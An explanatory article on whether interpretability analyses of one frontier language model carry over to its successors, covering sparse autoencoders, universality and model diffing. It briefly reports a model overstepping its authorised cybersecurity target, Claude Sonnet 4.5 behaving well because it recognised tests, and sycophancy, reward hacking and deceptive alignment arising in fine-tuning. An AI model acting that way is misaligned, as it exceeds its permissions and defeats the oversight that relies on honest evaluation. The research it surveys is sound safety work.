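# Does reverse-engineering one frontier AI model help with the next?

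## What an analysis of a model contains, and what changes when the model is replaced

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out what the internal parts of a neural network represent and compute. Its main subject today is the large language model, a network that reads text as tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts the next one. Developers train such a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. They do not write the rules it uses to predict, and the finished weights come with no documentation, so interpretability researchers try to supply some afterwards.

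Reverse-engineering a model is slow. In *Zoom In*, an early statement of the field's programme, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) drew on thousands of hours of studying individual neurons, yet said they had only scratched the surface of a single image-recognition network, InceptionV1. Frontier models, the most capable of their day, are far larger, and their developers replace them every few months. How much of an analysis still applies to the new model depends on what the analysis contains and how the developer made the new model.

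### Activations, features and the tools for finding them

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer computes a list of numbers, called the activation, which the next layer takes as its input. Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show how the basic tools work. In a two-entry activation, the first entry could grow with how French the text is, and the second with how much it resembles computer code. A programming tutorial in French might then produce the activation (3, 1).

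A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as "French" or "code". Olah and colleagues proposed that features correspond to directions in the space of activations. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, which are the individual entries. They often found single neurons most useful to look at, but other combinations sometimes worked better. In the imaginary layer, French has the direction (1, 0) and code the direction (0, 1). Suppose the next layer scores "le" as a possible next token by doubling the first entry and subtracting the second. For (3, 1), the score is 5.

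A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from activations, such as the rule "French if the first entry exceeds 2". In practice, researchers fit the rule to examples with known answers. Steering means adding a direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour. For example, adding (2, 0) to (3, 1) gives (5, 1) and raises the score of "le" from 5 to 9. Ablation means removing or neutralising a component to see what depends on it. Setting the French entry to zero changes (3, 1) to (0, 1) and lowers the score from 5 to −1.

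Real networks are rarely this simple. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no subtle property that the three share. They point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, that one connection is effectively 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. They attribute such neurons to superposition, in which the network spreads each feature over many neurons, presumably to fit more features into a limited number of neurons.

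For example, the two-entry layer can represent French, code and legal language as three directions 120 degrees apart. If a text has only one of these properties, with strength 1, the reading along that property's direction is 1 and the reading along each of the others is −½. Setting negative readings to zero then recovers the right answer. If French and code occur together, each with strength 1, both readings are ½, half the true strength. Packing features this way causes little error as long as few of them are active at once.

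A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the packing. It is a small separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, start from a standard version with two steps, where x is the activation:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

E is the encoder matrix, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The result z is a list of strengths, one for each dictionary entry. The decoder matrix D holds a direction for each entry, b and c are learned offsets, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, the squared error plus a penalty on the total strength, which drives most of z to zero. Gao and colleagues prefer a variant that drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and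 further tests are needed to establish whether it is a feature.

Explained variance measures how much of the activations a dictionary captures. Gao and colleagues divide the dictionary's squared error by that of a baseline that always predicts the mean activation, and explained variance is one minus that ratio. A dictionary with the three directions above as its latents, simple dot products as its encoder and no offsets perfectly reconstructs the activation for a text that is only French. For a text with both French and code, it recovers each at half strength, so the squared error is a quarter of the baseline's and the explained variance is 75 per cent.

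Even a dictionary that scores highly is only a partial description of the model it was made for. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations, using 40 billion tokens. It scored 98.2 per cent on a common measure, which compares the loss in prediction quality when the dictionary's reconstructions replace the activations with the loss when the activations are deleted altogether. But with the reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of its computing power.

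Researchers make latents readable by labeling them with short descriptions of what activates them. A language model usually writes these labels from sample texts on which the latent fires. The labels tend to be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". In earlier work, the label "stop" earned a high score for this feature because the score depended mainly on covering the cases where the feature fires and fell little when the label also covered cases where it doesn't.

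The last term is the circuit, a set of components and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Zoom In* uses the example of a family of curve detectors in InceptionV1, each of which responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels at one orientation. An earlier, cruder curve detector connects to a later one through a 5-by-5 grid of weights, and the strong positive weights in that grid lie along a curve. The later detector therefore fires when the earlier one detects pieces of curve at positions along that curve.

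### The parts of a finished analysis

An analysis of a real model produces several different things, and there is no reason to expect them all to become outdated at the same rate.

The methods and code are not tied to a particular model's weights. Gao and colleagues used the same method on GPT-2 small and on a series of models up to GPT-4, and released the code. The settings transfer less well than the code. Gao and colleagues read activations three-quarters of the way through the layers of GPT-2 small but five-sixths of the way through those of the GPT-4 series, and the best learning rate changed with the size of the dictionary.

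Trained dictionaries are lists of numbers that make sense only in the coordinates of one layer of one model. Retraining them for a new model takes a lot of compute, and larger models require more. With the number of active latents held constant, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error. The number of training tokens needed grew roughly as the 0.65th power of the number of latents, so doubling the dictionary takes about 57 per cent more tokens, each passing through a network twice as wide.

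A label is an ordinary English description attached to a numbered entry in the dictionary, such as latent 4,512, and the number is meaningless without that dictionary. A later team can still reuse the descriptions as a list of things to look for.

A circuit can be described by its location in a network and by the algorithm it carries out. A curve detector in InceptionV1, for example, is a particular unit in a particular layer, and knowing that location doesn't help in any other network. Its algorithm, which assembles a curve from shorter pieces of curve at matching orientations, could in principle appear in another network at a different location. Researchers who report that a circuit "carries over" may mean either the location or the algorithm. A claim about the algorithm requires much less to be true, because the circuit doesn't have to be in the same place.

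Validation tests are the inputs and procedures used to check whether an interpretation is right. Olah and colleagues gave seven for the curve detectors. For example, they generated artificial curves and checked that the neurons fired only near the expected orientation. They also rotated natural images and saw one detector stop firing as its neighbour started, and they set weights by hand according to their theory to see whether the result behaved like the original. They stress that none of the seven tests is specific to curves. The images do not depend on InceptionV1, so anyone can show them to another network. The same is true of the 61 yes-or-no classification datasets that Gao and colleagues used to check whether their latents included expected features such as sentiment. These tests arguably deserve more attention in discussions of transfer, because researchers need them to check whether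 anything else has transferred.

Finally, an analysis may contain conclusions about behaviour, for example that a model oversteps its instructions because of an identified internal mechanism. The next model may not show that behaviour at all. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a cybersecurity task is difficult or impossible. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra, released eight weeks later, never did. Even an accurate internal explanation of Sol's overstepping would have had nothing to explain in Astra's results on that test.

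### Why the numbers cannot simply be copied

Even if a successor has exactly the same features as its predecessor and behaves identically on every input, the old dictionary, probes and steering directions may not work unchanged. The two-entry layer shows why this can happen.

We can rotate the activation space clockwise by 90 degrees, so that every activation (p, q) becomes (q, −p), and adjust the weights that read the layer to compensate. The activation for the French programming tutorial changes from (3, 1) to (1, −3), and the weights for the "le" score change from (2, −1) to (−1, −2). The new score is (−1)(1) + (−2)(−3) = 5, as before. The two changes cancel for every input, so no test of the model's outputs could distinguish the two versions. In matrix terms, the activation x becomes Rx and the reading weights W become WRᵀ, and WRᵀRx = Wx because RᵀR is the identity.

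Inside the model, however, the direction (1, 0) used to represent French and now represents code. French has moved to (0, −1). The old French probe used to return 3 and now returns 1, the strength of code. The old steering vector (2, 0) used to raise the score of "le" from 5 to 9, but now lowers it to 3 because it adds code. Setting the first entry to zero used to cut the score to −1 and now raises it to 6.

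An old dictionary with one latent for French and one for code does no better. Given (1, −3), it outputs French at strength 1 and code at zero, when the correct values are French at 3 and code at 1. The error does show up here in explained variance, which falls from 100 per cent to 10 when measured against a baseline of zero.

Other changes are harder to notice. If the two entries swap places, along with the weights that read them, (3, 1) becomes (1, 3). The outputs are again unchanged, and the old dictionary reconstructs the new activations perfectly, but every label is wrong. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that the labels still apply, and only a validation test (feeding in French text and seeing which latent fires) would reveal the mistake.

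In real networks, an arbitrary rotation preserves the outputs only where the surrounding weights act linearly on the space. Where the network applies a function such as ReLU to each entry separately, most rotations would change the outputs. Reordering the neurons along with their connections never changes the outputs, and a layer with thousands of neurons has an enormous number of possible orderings. There is no reason to expect two training runs that start from different random weights to arrive at the same one.

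If the rotation R is known, replacing E with ERᵀ, D with RD and b with Rb makes the old dictionary work perfectly on the new model, and its labels still apply. For real models, R is unknown and has to be estimated from data. Fitting a simple map of this kind between two models is called stitching. Such a rotation may not exist, because a real successor may also have features that its predecessor lacked. Whether two models have the same features is therefore a separate question from whether those features are in the same place.

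### Four kinds of successor

Whether coordinates change depends largely on where the successor's weights come from. Developers train a frontier model in two broad stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which predicts text. Post-training, including reinforcement learning (practicing tasks and being rewarded for success), turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions, writes code and refuses some requests.

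A replacement model differs least from the old one when it is the same base model with further post-training. Its training starts from weights the old model also had and moves some distance from them. The layers and activation sizes stay the same, and nothing in post-training would rotate the whole activation space, so a dictionary trained on the old model is a reasonable first guess for the new one. Anyone with access to the new model can measure in an afternoon how much of the variance in its activations the old dictionary explains. Researchers can also train a crosscoder, which is a single dictionary fitted to both models at once.

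Continued pretraining continues training a model to predict text from its existing weights, usually on newer or different data. The old and new models' coordinates again have a common starting point. But the training can be long and can add knowledge in every area, so features have more opportunity to drift. The developer also still has to repeat the post-training.

When a developer retrains a model from scratch on a similar architecture (the plan of layers and connections), the new model starts from different random weights than the old one, so the rotation problem applies in full. The mismatch is easy to miss because, if the activations have the same length as before, the old dictionary still runs without an error message and returns strengths and labels that look normal.

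When a model is retrained from scratch with a new architecture, tools built for the old model often fail in ways that are at least easy to notice. If activations had 8,000 entries and now have 12,000, the old encoder matrix cannot multiply them. The new model may also have a different number of layers, or parts with no counterpart in the old one, so it may not be obvious which layers to compare.

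### What the developers have made public

Published release dates show how quickly models are replaced. The Anthropic dates below come from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), which run to mid-November. Most of the OpenAI dates come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). The GPT-6 Astra date comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the GPT-6.1 Sol date comes from a later OpenAI product update (2026). 9to5Mac reported the months for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) gives the GPT-5.5 date. The GPT-6.2 date comes from a copy of OpenAI's notes in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

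| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Aug–Sep 2025 | Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep) | GPT-5 (Aug), GPT-5-Codex (15 Sep) |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | Haiku 4.5 (15 Oct), Opus 4.5 (24 Nov) | GPT-5.1 (Nov), GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (19 Nov), GPT-5.2 (Dec) |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | Opus 4.6 (5 Feb), Sonnet 4.6 (17 Feb) | GPT-5.3-Codex (5 Feb), GPT-5.4 Thinking (5 Mar) |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 Jun), Sonnet 5 (30 Jun) | GPT-5.5 (23 Apr) |
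| Jul–Sep 2026 | Opus 5 (24 Jul), Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 Sep), Opus 5.5 (22 Sep), Sonnet 5.5 (28 Sep) | GPT-5.6 Sol (9 Jul), GPT-6 Astra (3 Sep), GPT-6.1 Sol (29 Sep) |
| Oct–Nov 2026 | Haiku 5.5 (7 Oct) | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol (18 Nov) |

Anthropic released seven versions of its Opus model in under fourteen months, 42 to 111 days apart. Developers also withdraw old versions quickly. OpenAI removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, about four months after their release.

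It is much less clear which of these releases share a base model. Anthropic does not name a base model for any release in its notes, so outsiders cannot tell from them whether Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are built on one pretrained model or several, and the version numbers do not show this either. OpenAI says that o3-pro uses the same underlying model as o3, calls GPT-5-Codex a "variant" of GPT-5, and says that GPT-5.3-Codex combines the "training stacks" of Codex and GPT-5, which could mean shared weights or only shared methods. The clearest case among Anthropic's models is Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Samaa TV, a Pakistani broadcaster, reported Anthropic as saying that the two have the same underlying model. That fits the launch page, where Anthropic describes Fable 5 as a Mythos-class model made safe for general use, with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to Opus 4.8.

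When GPT-5.5 launched, The Next Web described it as the first base model that OpenAI had fully retrained since GPT-4.5. That implies that the GPT-5 models up to 5.4 were built on an older base, possibly with continued pretraining. OpenAI has neither confirmed nor contradicted this in its release notes.

Some indirect evidence appeared in late 2026, when Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and notes that this loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning. Two releases with the same base should therefore have the same loss, even if they behave differently.

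oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost equal losses, while their scores on a general capability index rise from 130 to 140. GPT-4o and o1 both have losses of about 0.904 and o3 has a loss of about 0.902, while their scores are 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5, with a loss of about 0.876, clearly has a different base model. The near-equal losses only hint at shared base models, since two separate training runs on similar data could also reach similar losses.

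A change in the loss is more informative than a match. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5 and finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) shows that the series runs up to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased model. Reinforcement learning cannot produce such a fall, so OpenAI must have changed its base models during 2026, either by continuing pretraining or by starting again. The recent releases therefore cannot all be post-trained versions of one set of weights. The curve does not show which method OpenAI used, which matters for reusing an old dictionary because features drift under continued pretraining but could be anywhere in a model trained from scratch.

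## Three views of what carries over

When a developer retrains a model from scratch, the new model may form the same features as the old one in different places, or it may form different features. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues proposed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", which they called universality. This was the last of the paper's three claims, all of them deliberately speculative.

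Their evidence in 2020 was anecdotal, as they acknowledged. They had found curve detectors in four image-recognition networks with different designs. The same four networks also had a less obvious feature, the high-low frequency detector, which fires when one side of an image patch is full of fine detail and the other side is smooth. Such patches often lie on the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. They suspected that universality was true, but could not yet tell whether simple visual features like these were typical or exceptional. A convincing test would have to show that the same features form in many models and that the same pattern of weights connects them in each. Showing that two neurons are correlated is not enough, because a fur detector and a detector for dogs' bodies fire on many of the same photographs.

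How much carries over affects what kind of research is worth doing. Olah and colleagues compare the study of circuits with cell biology. If every species had cells with completely different organelles and proteins, biologists might give up on cells in general and study a few important species. If universality holds in the strongest sense, interpretability researchers can compile something like a periodic table of features and look for its entries in each model. If it is mostly false, they will have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models and "hope they stop changing every year". Olah and colleagues also allow for intermediate cases, where some lessons transfer and researchers have to learn others from scratch.

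Frontier models keep changing. Researchers can respond by accumulating findings from one model to the next, by studying only what changed, or by analysing every model from scratch. Each approach makes sense only if certain assumptions about neural networks are true.

### Strong and weak universality

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes strong and weak forms of universality. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that there are common principles to discover, but that any given model implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

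They tested the distinction on small networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group. Adding hours on a clock face is a simple case. A network can represent each hour a as an angle of 30 degrees times a. To add a and b, it combines the two angles and scores every possible answer c with

score(c) = cos(30° × (a + b − c))

For 7 + 8, the score is 1 at c = 3, where the angle is exactly one full turn, and lower at all the other hours. At c = 4, for example, it is 0.87.

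A second network could use 150 degrees an hour, which goes round the circle five times in twelve hours. Its score for 7 + 8 is also 1 at c = 3 and lower everywhere else, though at c = 4 it is now −0.87. Both networks always give the right answer, and anyone who has worked out the algorithm in one will recognise it in the other. But over the twelve hours, cos(30° × a) has zero correlation with both the sine and the cosine of 150° × a, so no affine map can turn one network's features into the other's, and stitching the two networks together would fail completely.

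Chughtai and colleagues found this sort of variation in trained networks. The networks consistently learned the general algorithm, but which versions of it they learned, how many, and in what order depended on the training settings and the random starting weights. The researchers took this as compelling evidence for weak universality and against the strong form, and concluded that interpreting one network is not enough to understand how others behave.

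A catalogue of features could still be useful despite this result. On a clock with 113 hours, one of the cases discussed, only 56 step sizes give different cosines, and mathematicians can list them in advance. Each new network uses a selection from that list. No single network would reveal the whole list, but once researchers had it, they could identify the next network's features quickly.

Nobody has such a list for language models, and researchers have mostly asked how far the features of two models overlap. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) classes its measurements under weak universality, in the looser sense that many features, but not all, recur from model to model. It reports signs of universality in some groups of latents and little similarity in many others. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based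 Language Models* (2024) found no definitive conclusion about the universality of features and mixed results for circuits.

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different things. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) distinguishes four ways two networks can be alike: in their outputs (functional universality), in the steps that produce those outputs (algorithmic), in the information their activations contain (representational) and in the jobs of their individual components (implementation). The two clock networks have the same outputs and the same algorithm. In one sense they also contain the same information, since each encodes the hour completely, but a linear comparison of their activations would show no similarity. Two researchers could therefore disagree about whether this pair shows universality and both be right, if one compared the algorithms and the other made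 a linear comparison of the activations.

### Findings accumulate

Chris Olah, who was first author on *Zoom In*, states the optimistic view most clearly in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023). If features and circuits are universal, he wrote, effort spent on one model can transfer to others. He thought universality would likely hold to at least some extent, so each feature researchers discover would be "a stable foothold in the future models we study".

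A language model predicts the next word better if it tracks certain properties of the text, such as whether a passage is in French, whether a quotation is still open, or whether a piece of code is inside a loop. A successor has to predict much the same kinds of text as its predecessor did, so training should push it to track the same properties. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis extends this argument to models trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images.

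Olah also speculated that there are many universal circuits, each of which reduces prediction error by some amount, and that models add circuits as they grow. Complex circuits may need simpler ones as stepping stones. His best example was the induction head, a component that continues repeated sequences. If "Mrs Dalloway" has already appeared in a text, an induction head makes "Dalloway" more likely after a later "Mrs". When induction heads form during training, they can cause a visible bump in the curve of prediction error. If he is right, a successor should have most of its predecessor's circuits plus some new ones, so a catalogue of the predecessor's circuits would still be correct but incomplete.

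A catalogue would do more than save time. *Towards Universality* (2024) argues that if features and circuits recur across architectures, researchers can be more confident that their findings from Transformers, the most widely studied architecture for language models, apply to language modelling in general. Comparing architectures might also reveal features that one family of models fails to represent.

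The weak point is the step from "both models need this information" to "both models have this feature". Both clock networks need to represent the hour, and training pushes them equally to do so, but it does not determine which angles they use. Whether real language models have this much freedom in how they represent information is an empirical question. Most of their features may well be closer to "is this French?", which a model can represent in fewer equally good ways than the hour.

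Another case for lasting knowledge does not rely on a catalogue of features. Leo Gao, first author on OpenAI's work on GPT-4's dictionary, made it in a personal essay of December 2025, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao expects artificial general intelligence to look very different from current models, so he wants knowledge that applies beyond them. He compares a safety method that works for unknown reasons to broken software that someone has fixed by toggling configuration options until it runs. Nobody can tell when such a fix will stop working, but someone who understands the mechanism has a better idea of which changes would break it.

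Gao would start with small models. He argues that an interpretable GPT-1 would teach researchers a lot about how to make an interpretable GPT-2. In this argument, researchers mainly carry over skill, along with any recurring patterns that make the algorithms more efficient. He does not claim that GPT-2 would have the same features as GPT-1, so his position is compatible with weak universality and even with fairly low overlap between models.

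One commenter on the essay argues that people can't fully understand a model because it absorbs more of the world's detail than any person can hold. The commenter also cites a technical obstacle called self-repair. When a researcher removes one part of a network, other parts compensate, so the researcher learns less from the removal than it seems. Even so, the commenter thinks many of the ambitious approaches are more likely than the alternatives to work on very different future systems.

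### Only the difference needs study

Programmers handle frequent new versions by focusing on what changed. A version-control system records every version of a program and displays the differences between any two, called a diff. Someone reviewing a ten-line change to a million-line program reads those ten lines and whatever they affect. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) apply the same principle to AI in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. They argue that as models become more complex, knowing what changed becomes more valuable than exhaustively analyzing each new model. Comparing two models to find what differs is called model diffing.

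Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that comparing models, or "diffing", can reveal problems nobody thought to test for, whereas an ordinary evaluation measures a behaviour its designers had in mind. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, and Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that diffing could hypothetically have flagged the change before the release. Developers already use the technique. Anthropic, for example, used it to track how Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being evaluated emerged during training.

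The argument is most persuasive when the successor is fine-tuned from its predecessor, meaning that the predecessor's weights are trained further. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) point out that fine-tuning typically uses far less computing power than pretraining. They expect the changes it makes to be limited in scope and easier to understand than the whole model, because pretraining has already built the model's general knowledge and basic circuitry.

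The changes may also be the part most worth understanding. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a forum post on the same project, notes that many worrying behaviours emerge during fine-tuning, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and deceptive alignment (behaving well in training while pursuing other aims). *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* goes further, saying that the difference likely captures most of the circuitry relevant to safety while leaving out many less relevant capabilities.

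Both halves of this argument are open to doubt. Earlier studies hypothesised that fine-tuning mostly shifts and repurposes abilities the base model already has, but Minder and colleagues say that conclusive evidence is still lacking. If GPT-4o and o3 share a base model, the gap in capability between them suggests that further training can also have large effects. Minder and colleagues also concede, in a footnote to their post, that base models probably show the worrying behaviours too, although fine-tuning is likely to change how often and when these occur.

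That footnote matters because a diff leaves out whatever both versions share. If the old and new models each flatter users in a fifth of their answers, a perfect comparison will show no difference in flattery. Programmers can usually ignore unchanged code because somebody wrote it, reviewed it and could explain it. Nobody has done the equivalent for a language model. Studying only the difference therefore works best when findings accumulate, meaning that an earlier analysis exists and still applies to the unchanged part.

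Small changes can also add up. Comparing each of Anthropic's seven Opus releases with the one before it would take six comparisons, and a behaviour could grow by an unremarkable amount each time. Comparing the newest release with the oldest would show the total change, but those two are the hardest to compare because they differ the most.

The analogy with version control is weakest when the developer retrains the model. If programmers rewrite a program in another language, a line-by-line diff marks every line as changed. Some model-diffing methods have the same limitation. One, published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, takes a dictionary trained before fine-tuning and continues training it on the fine-tuned model. This method depends on the two models already having nearly the same coordinates.

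Crosscoders avoid this requirement because they learn a separate direction in each model for every latent. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced them in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). They called their results very preliminary and did not understand many of the features they found. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that diffing has to work across architectures to be widely useful, since new releases often have new architectures, and they designed a variant for this purpose, the dedicated feature crosscoder.

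Models can also be compared by their outputs alone, as in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), which makes it possible to include closed models and models from different companies. If the paper's title is accurate, and simple methods that use a language model to describe the differences are competitive, an internal comparison has to offer something more, such as explaining why a behaviour changed or warning of behaviour too rare to appear in a sample of outputs.

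### Each model needs a fresh analysis

The most direct argument for starting again with each model comes from research on circuits. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, applied one procedure to four tasks in three small language models. The procedure worked each time, but the circuit it identified kept changing. Xu advises reusing the procedure on a new model but deriving the circuit from scratch. If circuits also vary this way in models with 70 billion parameters or more, a circuit found in Llama 3 70B would not transfer to Claude or GPT-4, and every frontier model would need its own analysis. Xu compares the changing circuits to vision in vertebrates, octopuses and insects, which all see but use different families of proteins to do it.

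This argument rests on a big assumption. All three models had about one billion active parameters, and they differed in training data, architecture or both. A frontier model and its successor may have much more in common. Xu also had only one training run of each model, so the study cannot show whether retraining the same model from different random weights would have changed the circuit. Xu suggests that models with similar architectures may build their circuits on a common mechanism, in which case researchers could still look for regularities across a whole class of models.

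*What, Where, and How* (2026), a comparison of models that process computer code, points out that SAE features are defined separately for each model, so the entries of two models' dictionaries have no prior correspondence. This is a second reason for starting again with each model, but it is weaker than it may appear because researchers can look for a correspondence after training both dictionaries.

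The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, led by Neel Nanda, reached a related position from experience. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains why the team gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. The team thinks most insights from a model that is far from future systems are not directly useful, and that the work is valuable mainly because it shows which methods succeed. For example, the team found latents that fire on the names of people and things the model knows facts about. Steering with these latents could make a model invent an answer where it would have said "I don't know". The team now considers this result more important as evidence that SAEs are good for exploration than for what it revealed about invented answers.

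This is close to saying that only methods carry over, but the team is comparing today's models with much more advanced ones. It does not say that an analysis of one release is useless for the next release a few months later.

In an essay published the same month, Gao also assumes that future systems will differ greatly from present ones. Gao concludes that researchers should pursue deep understanding, because superficial fixes will break first, whereas Google DeepMind concludes that they should spend less effort on the details of models that will soon be obsolete. The two disagree about whether an understanding of mechanisms will last longer than methods that have worked on real problems.

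Repeating an analysis for each new model is only a serious problem if the analysis takes a lot of work. Chughtai and colleagues concluded in 2023 that if universality is false, the field should shift towards scalable, more automated techniques that can be applied directly to the models people care about. In late 2025, Google DeepMind counted among the field's successes that researchers had systematised some investigations enough for AI agents to carry them out.

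Some useful analyses take little work even without agents. Anthropic's existing tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become better at recognising that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Anyone with access to a successor's activations could compute the equivalent vector in minutes, so it would hardly matter whether the old vector worked on the new model.

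Choosing the vector took more work than computing it. Google DeepMind reports that several vectors stopped the model from mentioning the test without changing what it did, and the researchers had to experiment further to understand what was happening. Analyzing each new model afresh will take a lot of work if this exploration has to start again with every release, but not if the next team can repeat the same steps in a day.

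Olah thought in 2023 that automating interpretability might prove necessary, because AI was improving exponentially and interpretability might have to use that improvement to keep up. But he worried about relying on one AI system to audit another. He wrote that there might be ways around this problem, but that many of them would make interpretability fail in the same circumstances as other safety methods. Automated analyses therefore still need checking, for instance with the validation tests from earlier models.

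Some researchers have contributed to more than one of these views. Nanda co-wrote both the paper that argued against strong universality and the one by Minder and colleagues on diffing, and he leads the team that now puts methods first. Olah wrote about stable footholds in 2023 and in 2024 co-wrote the paper that introduced crosscoders for diffing. The views are compatible, since a researcher can expect features to accumulate while also comparing models that share weights and tracing circuits afresh each time.

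### Where the views part

Most of the disagreement is about facts that researchers can measure. The table gives the answers that would best support each way of working. These answers follow from the arguments above, and nobody named here has endorsed a whole column.

| Question | Findings accumulate | Only the difference needs study | Each model needs a fresh analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do separately trained models learn the same features? | Yes, most of them, including complex ones | Enough of them to leave a short list of differences | Only some, mainly simple and common ones |
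| Can an old dictionary and its labels work on a new model? | Yes, after researchers fit a map between the two models | Yes with shared weights, perhaps after some further training | Not reliably, and training a new dictionary is safer |
| Do circuits recur when features do? | Yes, with the same algorithm, though perhaps in another location | Yes, except where training has changed them | No, models perform the same task with different circuits |
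| Does a new architecture matter? | Little, because the data and the task shape the features | It makes the difference larger, but still manageable | A great deal, and mainly the methods survive |
| How much changes in a successor with the same weights? | Little, so most old findings still hold | A limited set of features, which includes the worrying behaviours | Enough to make old findings unsafe without new tests |
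| Can diffing audit a successor retrained from scratch? | Yes, because shared features give a basis for comparison | Yes, and it finds the differences that affect behaviour | No, it misses important differences or reports false ones |
| Where do new capabilities come from? | Mostly new combinations of familiar features and circuits | Changes that a comparison can isolate | Mechanisms with no counterpart in the old model |
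| How much work must researchers repeat? | Mostly checks on known findings | An amount that depends on the size of the change | Nearly all of it, so the cost of each analysis is decisive |

The answers may not all support the same view. If features recur across models but circuits do not, a research team can reuse its feature labels but has to work out again how the new model uses those features. If diffing works well on models that share weights and badly on retrained ones, the right approach to a new release depends on whether it was built from the previous model's weights, which developers seldom disclose.

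Even a high overlap between models would not show that earlier work helps with the next one. Suppose that 80 of every 100 features in a successor also existed in its predecessor. If confirming that a feature has survived takes as much work as discovering it, a catalogue of the predecessor's features saves no work. And if the other 20 produce the successor's new and possibly dangerous abilities, the catalogue is least useful for the part of the model that most needs examination.

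## Do separately trained models learn the same features?

To say that 80 of every 100 features in one model also appear in another, researchers need a way to recognise the same feature in both. They have tried matching single neurons, matching dictionary latents and comparing activations as a whole. The results range from matches for about 1 per cent of neurons to near-perfect correlations between language models, and much of that range comes from differences in what each method can detect.

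### Matching single neurons

The most direct test is to run the same text through two models and look for neurons that fire on the same tokens. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues did this with five GPT-2 medium models that had the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. They kept the difference between the models as small as they could to get a rough upper limit on how much similarity to expect between models that differ more.

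The researchers correlated each of the 98,304 neurons in one model with every neuron in each of the other four over 100 million tokens, and kept the highest correlation. With so many candidates, some neuron will correlate fairly well without having the same function, so they subtracted the highest correlation with random mixtures of the other model's neurons. For example, a neuron whose highest correlation is 0.8 with a single neuron and 0.2 with a mixture has an excess correlation of 0.6.

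Only 1,253 neurons, about 1.3 per cent, had an excess above 0.5. The share was almost the same in Pythia-160M, a small open model, but 4.2 per cent in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues concede that the threshold is arbitrary, but the neurons that passed it usually had clear meanings. Some fired on one letter of the alphabet, one fired in medical text, and one lowered the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up on five more GPT-2 models, found that over 80 per cent of universal neurons stayed universal at later stages of training, and that ablating them made predictions significantly worse.

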